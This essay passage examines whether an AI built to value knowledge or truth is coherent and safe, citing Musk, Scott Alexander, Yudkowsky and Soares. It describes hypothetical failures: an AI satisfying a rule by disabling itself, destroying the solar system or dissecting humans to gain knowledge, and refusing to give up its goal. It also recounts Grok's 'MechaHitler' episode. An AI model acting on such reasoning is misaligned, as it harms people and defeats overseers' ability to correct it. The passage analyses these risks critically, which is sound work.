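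### A rule nobody can always obey

The always-acquire rule fails in the same example if the offer of A lasts only a moment. The AI could learn A, and it could learn B and C, so the rule requires it to learn all three. But learning A would prevent it from learning the others, and starting on the others would mean missing A, so it breaks the rule whatever it does.

Even in ordinary cases, learning one thing can rule out learning another. An astronomer who points her only telescope at one galaxy at midnight can't also use it to observe another galaxy at that moment. An answer that makes further knowledge impossible is an extreme case, because learning it rules out learning anything else.

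Whether this makes the rule inconsistent depends on what consistency requires. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980), the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus describes a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, each card should beat the other. Marcus still calls the rules consistent, because the cards could fall so that no conflict ever arose. By her standard the always-acquire rule is consistent too, since there could be a world in which learning one thing never interfered with learning another. But a designer needs a rule that an AI can follow in this world, where learning one thing sometimes does interfere with learning another.

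The AI can sometimes obey the rule by learning things in the right order. If learning A would prevent it from learning B, it has to learn B first. For a finite list without deadlines, some order works as long as these requirements don't form a cycle.

| What the AI is choosing from | Can it get everything by choosing the right order? |
|---|---|
| One knowledge-ending answer that stays available, and a finite list of other facts | Yes, if it leaves the answer for last |
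| The same, but the answer is available only today | No, unless it can finish the list today |
| Two knowledge-ending answers | No, because each prevents the other |
| One small sample, and two tests that each use it up | No, for the same reason |
| One knowledge-ending answer, and an endless list that it learns at a steady pace | No, because it never finishes the list |

The rule could be read as covering only what the AI *can* acquire, so that it no longer requires B or C once the AI has opened the box. On this reading, the quickest way to obey the rule is to open the box at once, because the AI will then have no knowledge left to acquire and will satisfy the rule forever. A designer who used this rule to produce an insatiable learner would have given the AI a good reason to disable itself.

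Another fix is to require the AI to acquire every piece of knowledge except those that would prevent it from acquiring others. But if there are two tests and only enough of a sample for one, each test prevents the other, so the AI can't run either and learns nothing. It would also have to refuse an enormous answer if accepting it prevented it from learning about seven pebbles. A more sensible instruction is to acquire as much knowledge as possible overall, which uses the more-is-better reading as a guide to action.

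### What the designer still has to specify

The instruction to treat all knowledge as good is incomplete until the designer says how to measure knowledge. If the AI counts facts, it will probably spend its time collecting trivial ones, such as the sizes of individual pebbles. If it counts bits, it may treat television static as a large amount of knowledge. Ross's remark about understanding suggests giving more weight to general principles, but there is no agreed way to decide how much more.

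Measuring the share of facts that the AI knows is worse. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, imagines an AI that wants to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. In training it explores the jungles of Guatemala and the moons of Neptune, which pleases everyone. Once it is powerful enough, it may prefer to destroy the solar system, because it can then be sure that it knows every fact about what is there. God offers Lessing complete knowledge by telling him everything, whereas this AI would get it by destroying what there was to know.

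Musk's phrase joins two aims that need different measures. A curious AI wants to know more, while a truth-seeking one may just want to be wrong less often. Suppose an AI has 100 beliefs, 2 of them false. If it opens the box, it gains one true belief and stops learning. If it keeps learning instead, it forms another 1,000 beliefs, 5% of them false.

| | True beliefs | False beliefs | Share that are false |
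|---|---|---|---|
| It opens the box | 99 | 2 | 2.0% |
| It goes on learning | 1,048 | 52 | 4.7% |

An AI that wants true beliefs should leave the box shut, but one that wants as few mistakes as possible should open it, because it will then never form another belief and so can't make another mistake. The designer could avoid this by giving the AI a fixed list of questions and counting "don't know" as an error, but would then have to decide which questions go on the list.

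He also has to choose a time horizon. A sailor who discounts the future heavily may steer for the Sirens, and an agent that looks only a few steps ahead may accept a disabling observation. An AI that its owner plans to replace next month may likewise accept an answer that ends its learning, since it would lose only four weeks of learning.

Finally, the designer has to say whose knowledge counts. In *Understand the Universe*, SpaceXAI says that it builds AI "specifically to advance human comprehension and capabilities". At the 2023 launch, a member of the founding team expressed a similar view, according to Readwise's transcript: "We're not going to understand the universe and not tell anyone." If human knowledge counts, the AI can burn up in a planet's atmosphere like a probe, provided that people receive its readings. If only its own knowledge counts, it should refuse, and it has no reason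 to share what it finds unless sharing helps it learn more.

### One disabled copy among a thousand

A person who opens the milder box has only one mind, but a company can run many copies of an AI at once, so an answer that disables one copy needn't stop the others from learning.

Suppose there are 1,000 copies of an AI, each working on something different. Each would learn 5 units of knowledge a year for ten years, so together they would learn 50,000 units. One of them reads a string of characters that leaves it unable to learn anything more. The group loses the 50 units that this copy would have learned, or 0.1% of the total. If the other copies can take over its work, the group may lose even less.

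How much humans and AIs gain overall depends on whether anyone else can safely have the answer. If reading the string would disable any copy of the AI, passing it to other copies would be a disaster. But people may be able to read it safely, as an ordinary fact, because human brains don't run the AI's software. If it is worth 100 units to the company's engineers, humans and AIs together come out 50 units ahead, although the copy that read the string will never learn anything again.

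One copy could reason this way and volunteer, but the other 999 may do the same. They run the same program, so if they all receive the same offer with the same information, they will probably all make the same choice. All 1,000 would then be lost, though each expected to be the only one. The engineers would have one answer worth 100 units instead of 50,000 units of learning. The designer can prevent this by numbering the copies and letting only the first one read the string.

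An AI that cares about "my knowledge" also needs to know whether "my" includes its copies. If so, the first copy can coherently give up its own learning for the group. If "my" means only the copy doing the thinking, the first copy may refuse to give up its learning, and each of the others may still hope that it agrees.

### Is a curious AI a safe one?

A goal can be consistent and still be dangerous. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It ranks outcomes by the number of cubes, so its preferences aren't circular, and a universe full of cubes could exist, but it would have no room for people. A designer who has settled how to measure knowledge, over what period, and how to count copies still has to ask what the AI would do to people.

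Musk thinks that a curious AI would look after us. NBC San Diego quotes him as saying in 2023 that it would be "pro-humanity", because humanity is "much more interesting than not humanity". He made the same argument to Patel in 2026, saying that he loves Mars but finds it rather boring because it is a lot of rocks. He also distrusts programming morality into an AI, because someone has to decide whose morality to use, and he worries that an AI with a clear idea of goodness could flip into its opposite. People call this flip the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's evil counterpart in the Super Mario games.

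His main argument, like the one for leaving the Herculaneum scrolls closed, is about quasi-option value. Killing everyone is irreversible, and an AI that did it would never find out what people would have done next. He told Patel that the AI would gain only a tiny increase in the number of identical robots and would lose the information associated with humanity.

But a librarian who wants as much knowledge as possible keeps the scrolls in drawers, and may destroy three in every hundred to learn how to read the others. Alexander suggests that a curious AI might treat humans similarly. It might let half of them flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, or dissect a few thousand and then simulate the rest using few resources. He notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats, but once they saw what happened, they went back to other experiments, including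 ones in which rats drowned. If an AI keeps people only because it can learn from them, it has less reason to keep them as it learns more.

Patel raises a related objection, that humans may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk answers that variety matters as well as quantity. That may be a reason to keep some humans among the robots, but it doesn't determine how many, or in what condition. Musk compares this to how humans treat chimpanzees, which they could have exterminated but instead keep in protected areas. He doesn't expect humans to stay in control of something vastly more intelligent than they are. Patel also points out that physicists did excellent work for the Nazis and the Soviet Union, so seeking the truth about physics doesn't seem to make anyone good. Musk replies that those physicists were stuck in the systems they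 worked under, and that he is talking about probabilities rather than certainties.

Alexander also argues that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Trainers reward an AI for behaving curiously, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour during training. One AI might care about complexity, and since random noise is more complex than people, it might eventually want to replace them with noise. Another might be curious only about things that exist, and ban humans from having children. He also doubts that the Waluigi effect is common, since OpenAI trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and it hasn't started to praise Hitler. If goals did flip, Musk's AI would be no safer than the others, because a curious AI would turn into one that prefers moon dust to cities.

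Something like the training problem appeared in 2025, when xAI told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a supplement to their book on superintelligence, Yudkowsky and Soares take this as evidence that nobody can engineer exact desires into an AI. The incident is good evidence that telling a chatbot to be truthful doesn't make it truthful, but it reveals little about how an AI that really did value truth would behave. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that valued truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, healthy and free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

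They also doubt that an advanced AI would be curious the way people are. Raccoons and humans investigate things partly because they enjoy it, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could decide what to investigate without enjoyment, by estimating the *value of information*, meaning how much a fact is likely to help with its other goals. It would always look into a strange squawk from the bathroom, but it would dig up a discoloured patch of ground only when digging took little effort. The box isn't much of a puzzle for this AI, because if it wants titanium cubes, it opens the box only if the answer will lead to more cubes than everything else it could learn and do.

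They add that an AI with a basic drive towards curiosity might replace that drive with this calculation, because the calculation is more efficient. That seems likely if the drive is only a means to other things, but much less likely if the AI values knowledge for its own sake. They say that the cube-making AI would refuse to become an AI that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. An AI that valued knowledge should refuse to stop valuing it for the same reason. Musk's plan is therefore hardest to undo if it works as he intends.

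Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders, at least for now. Musk could order it to be curious, and if it started to dissect people, he could tell it to stop. He might give it contradictory orders on different days, but he would still be able to change his mind.
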